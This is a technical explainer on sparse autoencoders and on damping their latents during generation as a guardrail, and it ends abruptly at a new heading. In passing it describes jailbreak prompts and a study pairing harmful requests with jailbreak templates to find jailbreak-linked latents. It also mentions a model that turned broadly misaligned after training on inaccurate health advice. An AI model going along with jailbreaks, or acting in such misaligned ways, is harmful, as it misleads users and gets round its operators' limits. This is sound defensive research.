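# Damping Sparse-Autoencoder Features During Generation as a Guardrail, and Why Polysemantic Features Resist It

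## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what is one of its features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It converts that activity, a long list of unlabelled numbers, into a short list of active entries from a large dictionary. The dictionary's entries are called features, and many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. If a feature corresponds to a topic that a model's operator wants to keep out of its answers, the operator can turn the feature down while the model generates text, and the topic should then fade from the output. Researchers have tried this kind of guardrail on language models, image generators and robots. Whether it works depends a good deal on how closely the feature matches the topic, and often the match is only rough.

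### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, this vector has 768 entries.

SAEs rest on the assumption that concepts lie along directions in the space of activations. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the assumption as a sum. If features are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a fixed direction. The computation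 that detects that a text is about chemistry can be arbitrarily nonlinear, as long as its result is added to the activation along a fixed direction. There is also an engineering reason to expect concepts to have their own directions. The next layer starts with a linear operation, so one unit there can pick up such a concept in a single step.

A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore store many more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, and demonstrated it by training tiny networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other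 three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposed pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

This arrangement makes the features interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, measuring along either neighbour gives 0.31 even though that neighbour is inactive. Measuring along either of the other two directions gives −0.81, which a filter that discards negative numbers removes. The arrangement is worthwhile only when features are rare enough that two are seldom active at once.

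A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Researchers found that many neurons, the individual units inside a layer, looked polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a vision neuron that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition later became the standard explanation for such neurons. If a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons, not every concept can have its own neuron.

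Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition, and the research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains the distinction. Bricken and colleagues give a small example in which four equally likely, mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token, and the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires for feature A alone, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even without superposition.

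Researchers challenged this whole account in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, Cammarata withdrew some of the founding evidence, which Cammarata had helped to collect, and attributed the early vision model's messy neurons to its architecture and to weak tools. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations taken separately) have one main function. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

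Cammarata's percentage depends, as Cammarata admits, on the threshold for what counts as one thing. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 open models and found that bigger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. A legible neuron may also be a poor one to switch off. One of Shone and Dunlap's neurons adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is clear, but turning it down to suppress talk of password cracking would presumably weaken the Gospel answer too.

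The dispute matters less for SAEs than it might seem, because many of them work on the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. That vector has no neurons to analyze instead, and its coordinate axes are no more special than any other directions.

### How the autoencoder works

Let h be an activation with d entries. An SAE with n latents, where n is usually much larger than d, consists of an encoder matrix W_enc, a decoder matrix W_dec and an offset b. The version most relevant here is the top-k SAE that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained at OpenAI:

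```
z = TopK( W_enc (h − b) )
rebuilt activation = W_dec z + b
h = rebuilt activation + error
```

The encoder subtracts the offset b from the input and computes n scores, one for each latent. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so the resulting code z is almost entirely zeros. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by that latent's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to b. The reconstruction error is the part of the input that this sum misses, and it can also represent concepts.

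Each coordinate of z is a latent. Many papers call it a feature, which causes a lot of confusion because Elhage and colleagues use the same word for a property of the input. Each latent has an encoder row, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the activation.

Training adjusts the SAE's matrices to reduce the squared length of the error over a great many activations. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens to train their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents, on GPT-4's activations. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts, without using a list of concepts, and researchers hope that the parts that do this best are also ones a person would recognise.

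The pentagon shows both why the hope is reasonable and how it can fail. Suppose an SAE uses the five directions as both its dictionary and its encoder, with k set to 1. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the five scores are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. TopK keeps only the 1, which removes the interference, and the rebuilt activation is exact. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, their sum points along direction 2 with length 0.62. The SAE again rebuilds the activation exactly, but its only active latent is the one for feature 2, which was not active. Two dimensions are an extreme case, and a larger k lets more latents be active at once, but a low reconstruction error never guarantees that the right latents are active.

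### Ways of keeping the code sparse

Earlier SAEs let the number of active latents vary. They passed the scores through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their training loss included an L1 penalty, equal to a weight λ times the sum of the latents' values. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) compares the main designs.

| Design | Which latents stay active | How the trainer controls sparsity |
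|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Every latent with a positive score | Indirectly, through λ |
| Top-k | The k largest for each activation | Directly, through k |
| BatchTopK | In training, the B × k largest across a batch of B activations; in use, all above one shared threshold | Directly, as an average of k |
| JumpReLU | Every latent above its own learned threshold | Indirectly, through a penalty on the number of active latents |

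The L1 penalty penalizes the size of the active values as well as their number, so it pushes every value toward zero. Gao and colleagues measured this effect in the 2025 conference version of their paper. They froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searched for the values that would best reconstruct each activation. In ReLU SAEs, the best values were on average higher than the ones the encoder had produced, while top-k SAEs showed no such bias. This matters for removing a concept because when an encoder understates a latent, part of the latent's direction remains in the reconstruction error, which turning down the latent does not change.

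Top-k uses k latents on every token, even when fewer would be enough. BatchTopK lets the number vary, and Bussmann and colleagues saw it range from one latent on some tokens to more than 80 on others. It reconstructed activations better than top-k on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. Compared with JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error at every sparsity setting but did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest, k = 16. Under top-k, a latent can drop to zero because k others score higher on that token, whereas under a fixed threshold, whether it is active depends only on its own score.

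Increasing the dictionary size n lowers the error. In Gao and colleagues' tests, it also generally improves the latents by other measures, including how well single latents match 61 known distinctions such as sentiment or language. But large dictionaries tend to have many dead latents, meaning ones that have not fired in 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% of latents dead without countermeasures, and 7% dead in the 16-million-latent SAE, which used them. Increasing the number k also lowers the error, but it makes the latents harder to explain by simple patterns of tokens. In GPT-2 small, k = 512 is close to the activation's 768 dimensions, and the latents fire so often that the code is hardly sparse.

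A low reconstruction error is also not worth pursuing for its own sake. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly, without explaining anything, by giving each possible activation its own latent.

### How a latent gets its label

Training gives each latent a number but no description. To describe a latent, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent is most active, and look for what those passages have in common. A language model can also do this last step. Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude write an explanation of each latent from example passages, then use only that explanation to predict how active the latent would be on tokens Claude had not seen. They scored each explanation by how well the predictions matched the actual activity. They also tested whether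 the explanations helped Claude pick out the tokens that a latent makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to anyone who reads only the passages that activate them most strongly, and that the mixture becomes visible in passages with weaker activations. They therefore sampled evenly across the whole range of activation strengths, and a member of the team scored the samples without knowing which came from latents and which from neurons. The median latent scored 12 out of 14, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer could not form a hypothesis about it.

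Automated scores tend not to penalize labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word *stop*" scores well because it covers every case in which the latent fires, even though it also covers many in which the latent does not. They add that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

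Even a good latent therefore doesn't exactly match the concept in its label. The best-documented case is the Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer model. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its value is above 5. The latent also misses some Arabic. On five random examples of the prefix "al-", the equivalent of "the", it did not fire, but another Arabic latent did. Even for this latent, which Bricken and colleagues chose as an example because it was easy to analyse, an intervention would affect some text that is not Arabic and miss some that is.

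Most latents are harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a large fraction of the random activations they inspected, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic". Whether a unit counts as monosemantic can also depend on what one accepts as a single concept, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions of "feature" without committing to any. A guardrail leaves less room for choice because the operator has already decided what the concept is. A latent that covers all weapons may count as monosemantic to an interpretability researcher but still be too broad for an operator who wants to suppress only instructions for building them.

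### Guardrails, and the appeal of editing activations

A guardrail is any mechanism that keeps a deployed model's output within limits its operator has set. Usually it is a separate classifier that checks the finished answer. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *NExT-Guard* that when a model shows users its answer token by token, they have already read the text by the time the classifier flags it. Streaming safeguards score each token as it appears, but training one usually requires examples with a label on every token, and changing the policy means labelling and training again.

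Fang and colleagues use SAE latents to detect unsafe text without token labels. Their system adds up the activations of a few dozen latents that are more active on unsafe text, weighting each by how well it separates unsafe from safe text, and halts generation when the total passes a threshold. It uses the SAE only to decide when to stop. Averaged over three benchmarks of model responses, it reached an F1 score (a balance of missed cases and false alarms, out of 100) of 84.3, against 77.0 for the best competing streaming safeguard.

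Editing the activation is meant to let the answer continue without the unwanted part. The operator either damps the chosen latent, multiplying it by a factor between 0 and 1, or sets it to 0, and the model continues from the edited activation. The model's weights don't change, so no retraining is needed, and removing the edit restores the original model exactly. A new policy requires a new choice of latent. The method also requires an SAE, but free ones are available for some models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released JumpReLU SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

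The edit also targets a labeled latent, and there was early evidence that changing such a latent can steer a model's output. When Bricken and colleagues held a latent at a high value and sampled from their one-layer model, the generated text matched the latent's label.

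## How does turning down a latent change what the model produces?

To damp a latent during generation, the operator inserts the SAE at the layer whose activations it was trained to reconstruct. Each time the model runs that layer, a short piece of code reads the activation, edits it and passes it on.

### One forward pass, step by step

A forward pass is one run of the model, from the tokens so far to a prediction of the next one. With a damped latent, it goes like this:

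1. The model computes as usual up to the chosen layer, which produces an activation h for the current token.
2. The encoder turns h into the code z.
3. The operator's rule gives the chosen latents new values and leaves the others alone.
4. The decoder converts the change in the code into a change in the activation.
5. The inserted code adds that change to h, and the remaining layers continue from the result.
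6. The model picks the next token and appends it to the text, and the steps repeat.

*PSF-Med* (2026) describes one of the simplest real cases, an attempt to stop MedGemma 4B, which answers questions about medical images, from changing its answer when someone rephrases the question. Latent 3818 at layer 17 responds to how formal the wording is. The inserted code encodes the activation, multiplies this latent's value by its decoder direction, and subtracts the result from the activation before the forward pass continues.

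The subtraction reaches the output by two routes, the first of which is direct. The residual stream is a running sum, so whatever the edit removes at layer 17 is still missing after the final layer unless a later layer adds it back. The model then scores each token in its vocabulary by comparing the final activation with that token's vector. If u is a token's vector, removing 5 units of direction d changes the token's score by −5 (d · u), ignoring a rescaling step just before the comparison. The model converts scores to probabilities through exponentials, so if a token's score drops by 2, its odds against a token whose score stays the same fall to e⁻², or about 14%, of their previous value. Damping can therefore make a token much less likely without ruling it out.

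The other route runs through the later layers, which take the edited activation as input and may compute something different from it. Attention in these layers also lets each token draw on the activations of earlier tokens, so an edit at one token can affect all the text that follows. This part of the effect is hard to predict without running the model.

The encoder runs on every token, so the edit is larger when the latent is more active. Damping an inactive latent changes nothing. Some methods change activations only while the model reads the prompt. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026), for example, steers this way along SAE decoder directions to make a model decline questions it cannot answer. That may be enough for a decision the model makes before it starts to answer. But a model can also drift into an unwanted topic halfway through an answer, and the edit has to continue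 during generation to catch that.

### Keeping the part the SAE missed

Let z′ be the edited code and d_i the decoder direction of latent i. Putting z′ in place of z in the formula for the activation, and keeping the offset b and the reconstruction error, gives

```
h' = W_dec z' + b + error
   = h + Σ (z'_i − z_i) d_i
```

Only latents whose values have changed contribute to the sum. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) applies this update to vision models. It multiplies one latent by a factor γ, which changes the activation by (γ − 1) z_i d_i, so γ = 1 leaves the activation unchanged.

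The alternative is to replace the activation with the decoded version of the edited code, W_dec z′ + b. This discards the reconstruction error, and Gu and colleagues call it naive because the SAE's mistakes then mix with the effect of the edit.

Those mistakes are substantial. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that public top-k SAEs for the small Pythia language models leave between 6% and 17% of the variance in the activations unexplained. When Gao and colleagues substituted their 16-million-latent SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4, without editing any latent, the model's prediction loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A guardrail that replaces activations in this way worsens the model's predictions in a similar way on every token it processes, including tokens on which the unwanted latent is inactive.

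Researchers use both forms. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) zeroes a latent in a top-k SAE, decodes, and adds the error back, which is equivalent to the update above. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) keeps the error so that the edit stays incremental and does not degrade the model. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (Hatua, Cano and Subudhi, 2026) instead passes the decoded edit straight to the next layer. For image generators, *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) describes some methods that shift the original activation along a decoder direction and others that replace it with the edited reconstruction. Comparing results across the two forms requires care, since some of the damage under replacement may come from the reconstruction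 rather than the damping.

Keeping the error does leave in place any part of the unwanted concept that it holds.

### Four rules for the new value

The update leaves open what value a chosen latent should get. Four rules are common enough to need names.

| Rule | New value of an active latent | Change along its direction if the old value was 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant damping | γ z_i, with γ between 0 and 1 | −4 at γ = 0.2 |
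| Zeroing | 0 | −5 |
| Negative clamping | −m, a fixed number below zero | −(5 + m) |
| Graded damping | w_i z_i, where w_i = exp(−α c_i) | Between 0 and −4.9 at α = 4 |

Graded damping turns some latents down more than others. Hatua and colleagues use it in a study of dictionary size. They score each latent by its average activity on text the model should forget minus its average activity on text it should retain. They then select the 50 to 500 highest-scoring latents and rescale the scores within that group so that the highest becomes c = 1 and the lowest c = 0. At α = 4, the top-ranked latent keeps 1.8% of its value, one with a rescaled score of 0.5 keeps 13.5%, and the lowest-ranked one is unchanged. Selecting more latents lowers the group's minimum score, which raises the rescaled score of every latent already in the group except the top one, so those latents are damped more.

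Negative clamping goes further than removing a latent's contribution. Active latents have positive values, so setting one to a negative value adds the opposite of its direction to the activation. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) found zeroing ineffective. They instead set each chosen latent to a fixed negative value wherever it was active and left it at 0 elsewhere. They also tried multiplying the latent by a negative number, which makes a larger change where the latent is more active. The fixed value removed a similar amount of knowledge with fewer side effects, especially when they edited several latents at once.

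*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) applies the clamp more broadly. A rule called the trigger decides which inputs to edit. On those inputs, the method sets every chosen latent to the negative value on every token, not only on tokens where the latent was active. Where a latent was at 0, this adds the same vector each time.

The rules are hard to compare fairly because they move the activation by different distances. If the decoder direction has length 1, zeroing a latent with a value of 5 moves the activation by 5, while clamping the latent to −500, as Muhamed and colleagues do in some experiments, moves the activation by 505. If the clamp suppresses more, that might only be because it changes the activation more.

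The result of comparing two edits can even depend on how their strengths are matched, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. They took pairs of sentences with a singular and a plural subject, transferred the values of a fixed group of latents from one sentence to the other, and checked whether the model then preferred the other verb form, "is" or "are". They did this once with the encoder's values and once with values refitted to the same activations, rescaling the second edit to match the first. On 304 new inputs to a Llama model, the encoder's edit switched the preference 175 times. When they matched the total length of the two edits, the refitted version lost 11 of those switches and gained one. When they matched how far each edit shifted the model's whole next-token distribution, the two edits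 gave the same outcome on every input. The second method requires the model's output on the input being tested, so it can help diagnose differences, but an operator couldn't use it to fix a setting in advance.

### Why zero may not be low enough

It may seem odd that zeroing a latent could fail to remove its concept. One possible reason is that decoder directions overlap. Take a two-dimensional activation with no offset and two active latents:

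- Latent 1 has direction d₁ = (1, 0) and value 5.
- Latent 2 has direction d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and value 4.
- The reconstruction error is (0.1, −0.2).

The activation is 5 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) + (0.1, −0.2) = (7.5, 3.0). Latent 1 stands for the unwanted concept. Suppose later layers detect each concept by measuring the activation along its decoder direction.

| Edit to latent 1 | Edited activation | Measured along d₁ | Measured along d₂ |
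|---|---|---|---|
| None | (7.5, 3.0) | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Damping to 20% | (3.5, 3.0) | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Zeroing | (2.5, 3.0) | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Clamping at −2.5 | (0, 3.0) | 0 | 2.4 |

Zeroing latent 1 removes everything it contributed, but 2.5 remains along its direction. Latent 2 supplies 2.4 of that because its direction partly points the same way, and the error supplies the other 0.1. Only clamping latent 1 at −2.5 brings the measurement to 0. Latent 2 contributes 4 along d₂, but the clamp leaves only 2.4 there, even though latent 2 was not meant to be suppressed.

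All of this depends on how the later layers read the activation. Suppose they measure along (1, −0.75) instead, a direction at right angles to d₂, so that latent 2 contributes nothing to the measurement. Zeroing would then lower the measurement from 5.25 to 0.25, removing nearly all of it, and the clamp would overshoot to −2.25. Nobody has shown that real models read along decoder directions the way the first version assumes.

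Negative clamping could also work because the SAE's encoder simply detects the topic and the large vector the clamp injects then disrupts the model. Farrell and colleagues tested this by using the original latents to trigger the clamp but pushing along the directions of randomly chosen latents. In gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model from Google, this removed much less of the knowledge and raised the model's loss on ordinary text, so the specific directions mattered. In the older gemma-2b-it, random directions removed the knowledge just as well, so overlap can't be the main explanation there.

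### Damping before or after top-k selection

With a top-k SAE, the operator can damp a latent before selection, by changing its score, or after selection, by changing its value in the code. Suppose k is 2, four latents have scores of 5, 4, 3.8 and 0.5, and the operator wants to damp the first.

| Edit to latent 1 | Resulting code |
|---|---|
| None | 5, 4, 0, 0 |
| Damping to 20% after selection | 1, 4, 0, 0 |
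| Zeroing after selection | 0, 4, 0, 0 |
| Damping to 20% before selection | 0, 4, 3.8, 0 |

An edit made after selection affects only the latent the operator chose. Zeroing that latent leaves its slot empty, and damping it leaves a weaker value there. If the edit is made before selection, the damped score of 1 is below the third latent's 3.8, so the third latent takes the slot. This removes latent 1 entirely, although the operator meant to keep 20% of it.

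The newly selected latent can do harm. The update now adds 3.8 d₃ to the activation, but the activation already contained whatever made latent 3 score 3.8, so keeping the error counts it twice. A latent that scores high on the same token may well also represent a related idea. For example, if a dictionary has two latents for Arabic script, damping one before selection could cause the other to be selected.

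Li's measurements suggest how often damping one latent would let another replace it. In the public Pythia SAEs, which keep 16 or 32 latents per token, the best-scoring unselected latent is typically only 0.008 to 0.018 below the cutoff, in activation units, so there is nearly always a latent close enough to replace one that drops out. But the cutoff is only 6% to 15% of the highest score on the token. Damping the strongest latent to 20% of its value would therefore usually leave it above the cutoff and admit no other latent, while damping a weaker latent by the same factor could push it out.

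*The Alignment Veto* avoids the problem by editing after selection. It also doesn't arise in SAEs with fixed thresholds, such as JumpReLU SAEs and, after training, the BatchTopK SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues. In these SAEs, damping a latent's score can switch that latent off without switching on another.

### Which layer to edit

An edit at an early layer may come before the model has detected the unwanted concept in the text. At a late layer, earlier layers may already have acted on the concept, and the edit can influence only the few layers that remain. Gao and colleagues trained their SAEs three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through GPT-4, where they hoped to find many concepts before the model specializes in predicting the next token. In *PSF-Med*, the latent for formal wording was strongest at layer 17 of 34, where its average value was about seven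 times its value at layer 10 and more than three times its value at layer 25.

Researchers editing a model's knowledge have also intervened at earlier layers. Farrell and colleagues worked at layer 9 of 18 in gemma-2b-it and at layer 3 in gemma-2-2b-it, and Muhamed and colleagues also chose layer 3 in gemma-2-2b-it. Hatua and colleagues trained SAEs at every layer of four language models and found that the choice of layer mattered a lot, but found no pattern that held across the models, so an operator has to test several layers for each model and task.

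Editing several layers at once might catch a concept that later layers rebuild, but the edits interfere with one another. *ReSAE* (2026) notes that earlier edits change the activations a later SAE receives, which can then differ from its training data. It therefore subtracts the part of each activation that can be predicted from the edited earlier layer and encodes the rest. In Li's experiments, zeroing one latent changed which latents the next layer's SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases, while scaling it to 90% of its value did so in only 19% to 25%. Some of these changes come from the SAE's sharp cutoff for selecting latents. On the task Li tested, the changes in selection overstated how much the model itself changed.

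### Running cost

The extra work for each token is mostly one multiplication by the encoder matrix. In *PSF-Med*, zeroing a latent raised the time per answer from 624 to 636 milliseconds (1.9%) on an A100 graphics processor. Encoding took 8.2 of the extra milliseconds, and reading and subtracting the latent took 0.4. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an overhead of 8% to 9% for a more elaborate system, in which a second trained network selects what to steer at each token.

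A careless implementation can be far slower. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) reports 6.2 to 6.6 seconds per generated token with an SAE, against 0.4 seconds for a fine-tuned model. Since *PSF-Med* reports only a few milliseconds, most of that time probably comes from the software rather than the method itself. Preparing the SAE for a new topic took 62 seconds, against 334 for fine-tuning.

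Keeping the reconstruction error also saves computation, because the update needs only the decoder directions of the latents it changes. With a fixed-threshold SAE, the operator could skip most of the encoder too, since computing one latent takes only one row of the encoder matrix. A top-k SAE has to compute every latent to find the k largest.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) uses the SAE before generation to construct a few fixed vectors, then adds them to the model's activations as it generates. Because the SAE doesn't run during generation, this takes no more compute per token than ordinary steering. But without an encoder, nothing measures how active the unwanted latent is, so the method adds the same vectors even on tokens where the concept is absent.

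## How are the latents chosen, and when should the damping switch on?

An operator starts with a concept and a dictionary of perhaps 16,000 latents. The quickest way to find candidates is to search the latents' labels. In one experiment, Muhamed and colleagues used descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, to pick 20 latents for "Biology" and 20 for "Cybersecurity". Most methods ignore the labels and score the latents using example texts. The operator also has to decide when to apply the edit, because even well-chosen latents are sometimes active on harmless text.

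### Comparing a forget set with a retain set

The simplest score counts how often each latent is active and ignores how strongly. Farrell and colleagues used text related to bioweapons as the forget set and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. They dropped every latent active on more than about 1% of retain tokens, ranked the rest by how often they were active on forget tokens, and took the top few. This assumes that latents often active on the forget set carry the knowledge to be removed.

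The choice of retain set matters as much as the score. A latent for ordinary cell biology rarely fires on Wikipedia text, so it can look specific to bioweapons when Wikipedia is the retain set. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko et al., 2025) instead compares the forget set with harmless biology texts and lowers the cut-off to 0.01% of tokens, which should exclude most latents for general biology.

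Muhamed and colleagues account for how strongly each latent activates. They average its squared activation over forget tokens and divide by the same average over retain tokens. They keep the latents whose ratio reaches the 95th percentile, about 800 in a dictionary of 16,000. They then rank these by their forget average alone and take the top 20 or so.

A third score is the difference in mean activation between the two sets, which Hatua and colleagues use for graded damping.

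These scores can disagree completely, as three imaginary latents show:

| Latent | Value when active | Active on forget tokens | Active on retain tokens | Ratio of mean squares | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxins | 10 | 2% | 0.05% | 40 | 0.195 |
| Laboratory methods | 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 0.095 |
| Biology in general | 5 | 30% | 3% | 10 | 1.35 |

The frequency method drops "biology in general" because it exceeds 1% on the retain set, and ranks "laboratory methods" first. The ratio ranks "toxins" first. The difference in means favours "biology in general" because subtraction barely penalizes a latent that is common everywhere but much more common in the forget set. Damping that latent would probably cause the most collateral damage.

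### The Fisher-information argument

Muhamed and colleagues justify squaring the values with two theorems. The first uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data would determine an unknown parameter. If each activation equals the SAE's reconstruction plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each of its d dimensions, then the Fisher information about latent j's decoder direction, summed over the direction's entries, is (d/σ²) E[z_j²]. When a latent is more active, its direction affects the activation more, so the data determine that direction more precisely.

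This is a fact about the SAE's own weights, whereas a guardrail depends on what the language model does. The second theorem makes that connection under stronger assumptions. Suppose the model's output is also Gaussian, and that each unit of latent j shifts its mean by a fixed vector u_j in every context. Zeroing the latent then changes the output distribution by an average amount, measured as KL divergence, of

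```
influence of j on dataset D = (‖u_j‖² / 2σ²) · E_D[z_j²]
```

Dividing a latent's influence on the forget set by its influence on the retain set cancels ‖u_j‖² and leaves exactly the ratio of mean squares. But the method's last step ranks different latents by their averages on the forget set, and ‖u_j‖² doesn't cancel in that comparison. A latent with large values and a u_j near zero would rank high but have almost no influence. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that activation size alone may not rank latents by influence.

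The theorem also concerns zeroing latents, whereas the method clamps them to −c. In the same model, the squared size of that change is (z_j + c)². At c = 500, this is 250,000 for an inactive latent and 260,100 for one with a value of 10. The latent's activity therefore hardly matters, and u_j determines nearly all the difference between latents. The argument supports using the ratio to measure how specific a latent is, but it gives little reason to expect strongly clamping the highest-ranked latents to have the largest effect.

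### Paired prompts

Forget and retain texts usually differ in more than the unwanted concept. If the forget texts are scientific papers and the retain texts are encyclopedia articles, they also differ in style. Using pairs of prompts can remove much of this difference. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used such pairs in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* to find latents involved in jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse.

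They ran each harmful request once on its own and once inside a jailbreak template, and read the latents only on the request's tokens. The request's words are the same in both versions, so any change in the latents comes from the context. For each pair, they averaged each latent over those tokens in each version and subtracted one average from the other. They discarded latents that changed in more than 95% of pairs, as these probably respond to the templates' general style.

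For each remaining latent, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether the differences tend to go in one direction. It ranks the non-zero differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. At the 5% level, about 3,250 of 65,000 latents would pass by chance, so Assogba and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the latents that pass. They rank these latents by median difference divided by standard deviation. A latent whose difference is zero in more than half the pairs has a median of zero, so this ranking favours latents that change in most pairs.

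The method requires the request to appear word for word inside the jailbreak, so paraphrased attacks can't be used as training examples. It also suits behaviours better than topics. An operator who wants to suppress bioweapons knowledge would need the same words with and without the topic, and it isn't obvious what such a pair would look like.

### Attributing an output to latents

All these scores measure when a latent is active, but a latent can be active without affecting the answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, a study from OpenAI, estimate the effect directly. Let L be the model's loss on a completion (the negative logarithm of its probability), a_t the activation at prompt token t, ā the average activation over many prompts, and g_t the gradient of L with respect to a_t. The attribution of latent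 i is

```
δ_i,t = −(g_t · d_i) × ((a_t − ā) · d_i)
```

The first factor is how quickly the loss would rise if the activation's component along the latent's decoder direction shrank. The second is how far that component exceeds its average. Their product, δ, estimates how much the loss would rise if the component fell back to its average. If g_t · d_i is −0.3 and the component is 4 above average, δ is 1.2, so removing the excess should multiply the completion's probability by e⁻¹·², cutting it to about 30% of its previous value. One backward pass gives the gradient for all latents, whereas measuring the effects directly would take a separate run for each of the 2 million latents in a typical OpenAI SAE.

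To isolate a behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample two completions of the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without, and subtract their attributions. They tried this with 35 pairs from a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become more broadly misaligned. The 100 latents with the largest attribution differences included more that could steer a model toward or away from misalignment than the 100 with the largest activation differences. The two rankings differed in more than the score, though, because activations were compared between two models and attributions between completions from one.

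*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a general reason to expect that activation scores won't reliably predict an edit's effect. Example texts show the model's response only to activations that occur in them. If an edit moves the activation in a direction along which the examples never vary, many response functions fit the examples equally well but predict different effects for the edit. Correlations, mean differences and rank tests computed from the same examples can't determine which function is right, but the gradient can, at least for small edits.

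In one example from Guo and colleagues, a model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the top-ranked latent by an activation-based score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the effect of zeroing a latent in 91% to 97% of cases where there was any effect. A linear probe, which extrapolates from how activations and outputs vary together, was right in 17% to 35%. This is worse than guessing partly because the probe used only the last token, where many of the latents were never active, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong.

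Gradients are also reliable only over a limited range. Guo and colleagues found them still useful when they moved the activation by an amount equal to the latent's highest observed value, but mostly inaccurate at five times that distance. For a latent that peaks at 10, a clamp at −500 moves the activation by about fifty times the peak value. Attribution is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist latents for damping or zeroing, but a strong negative clamp needs to be tested directly.

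### Does a clear label make a latent a good handle?

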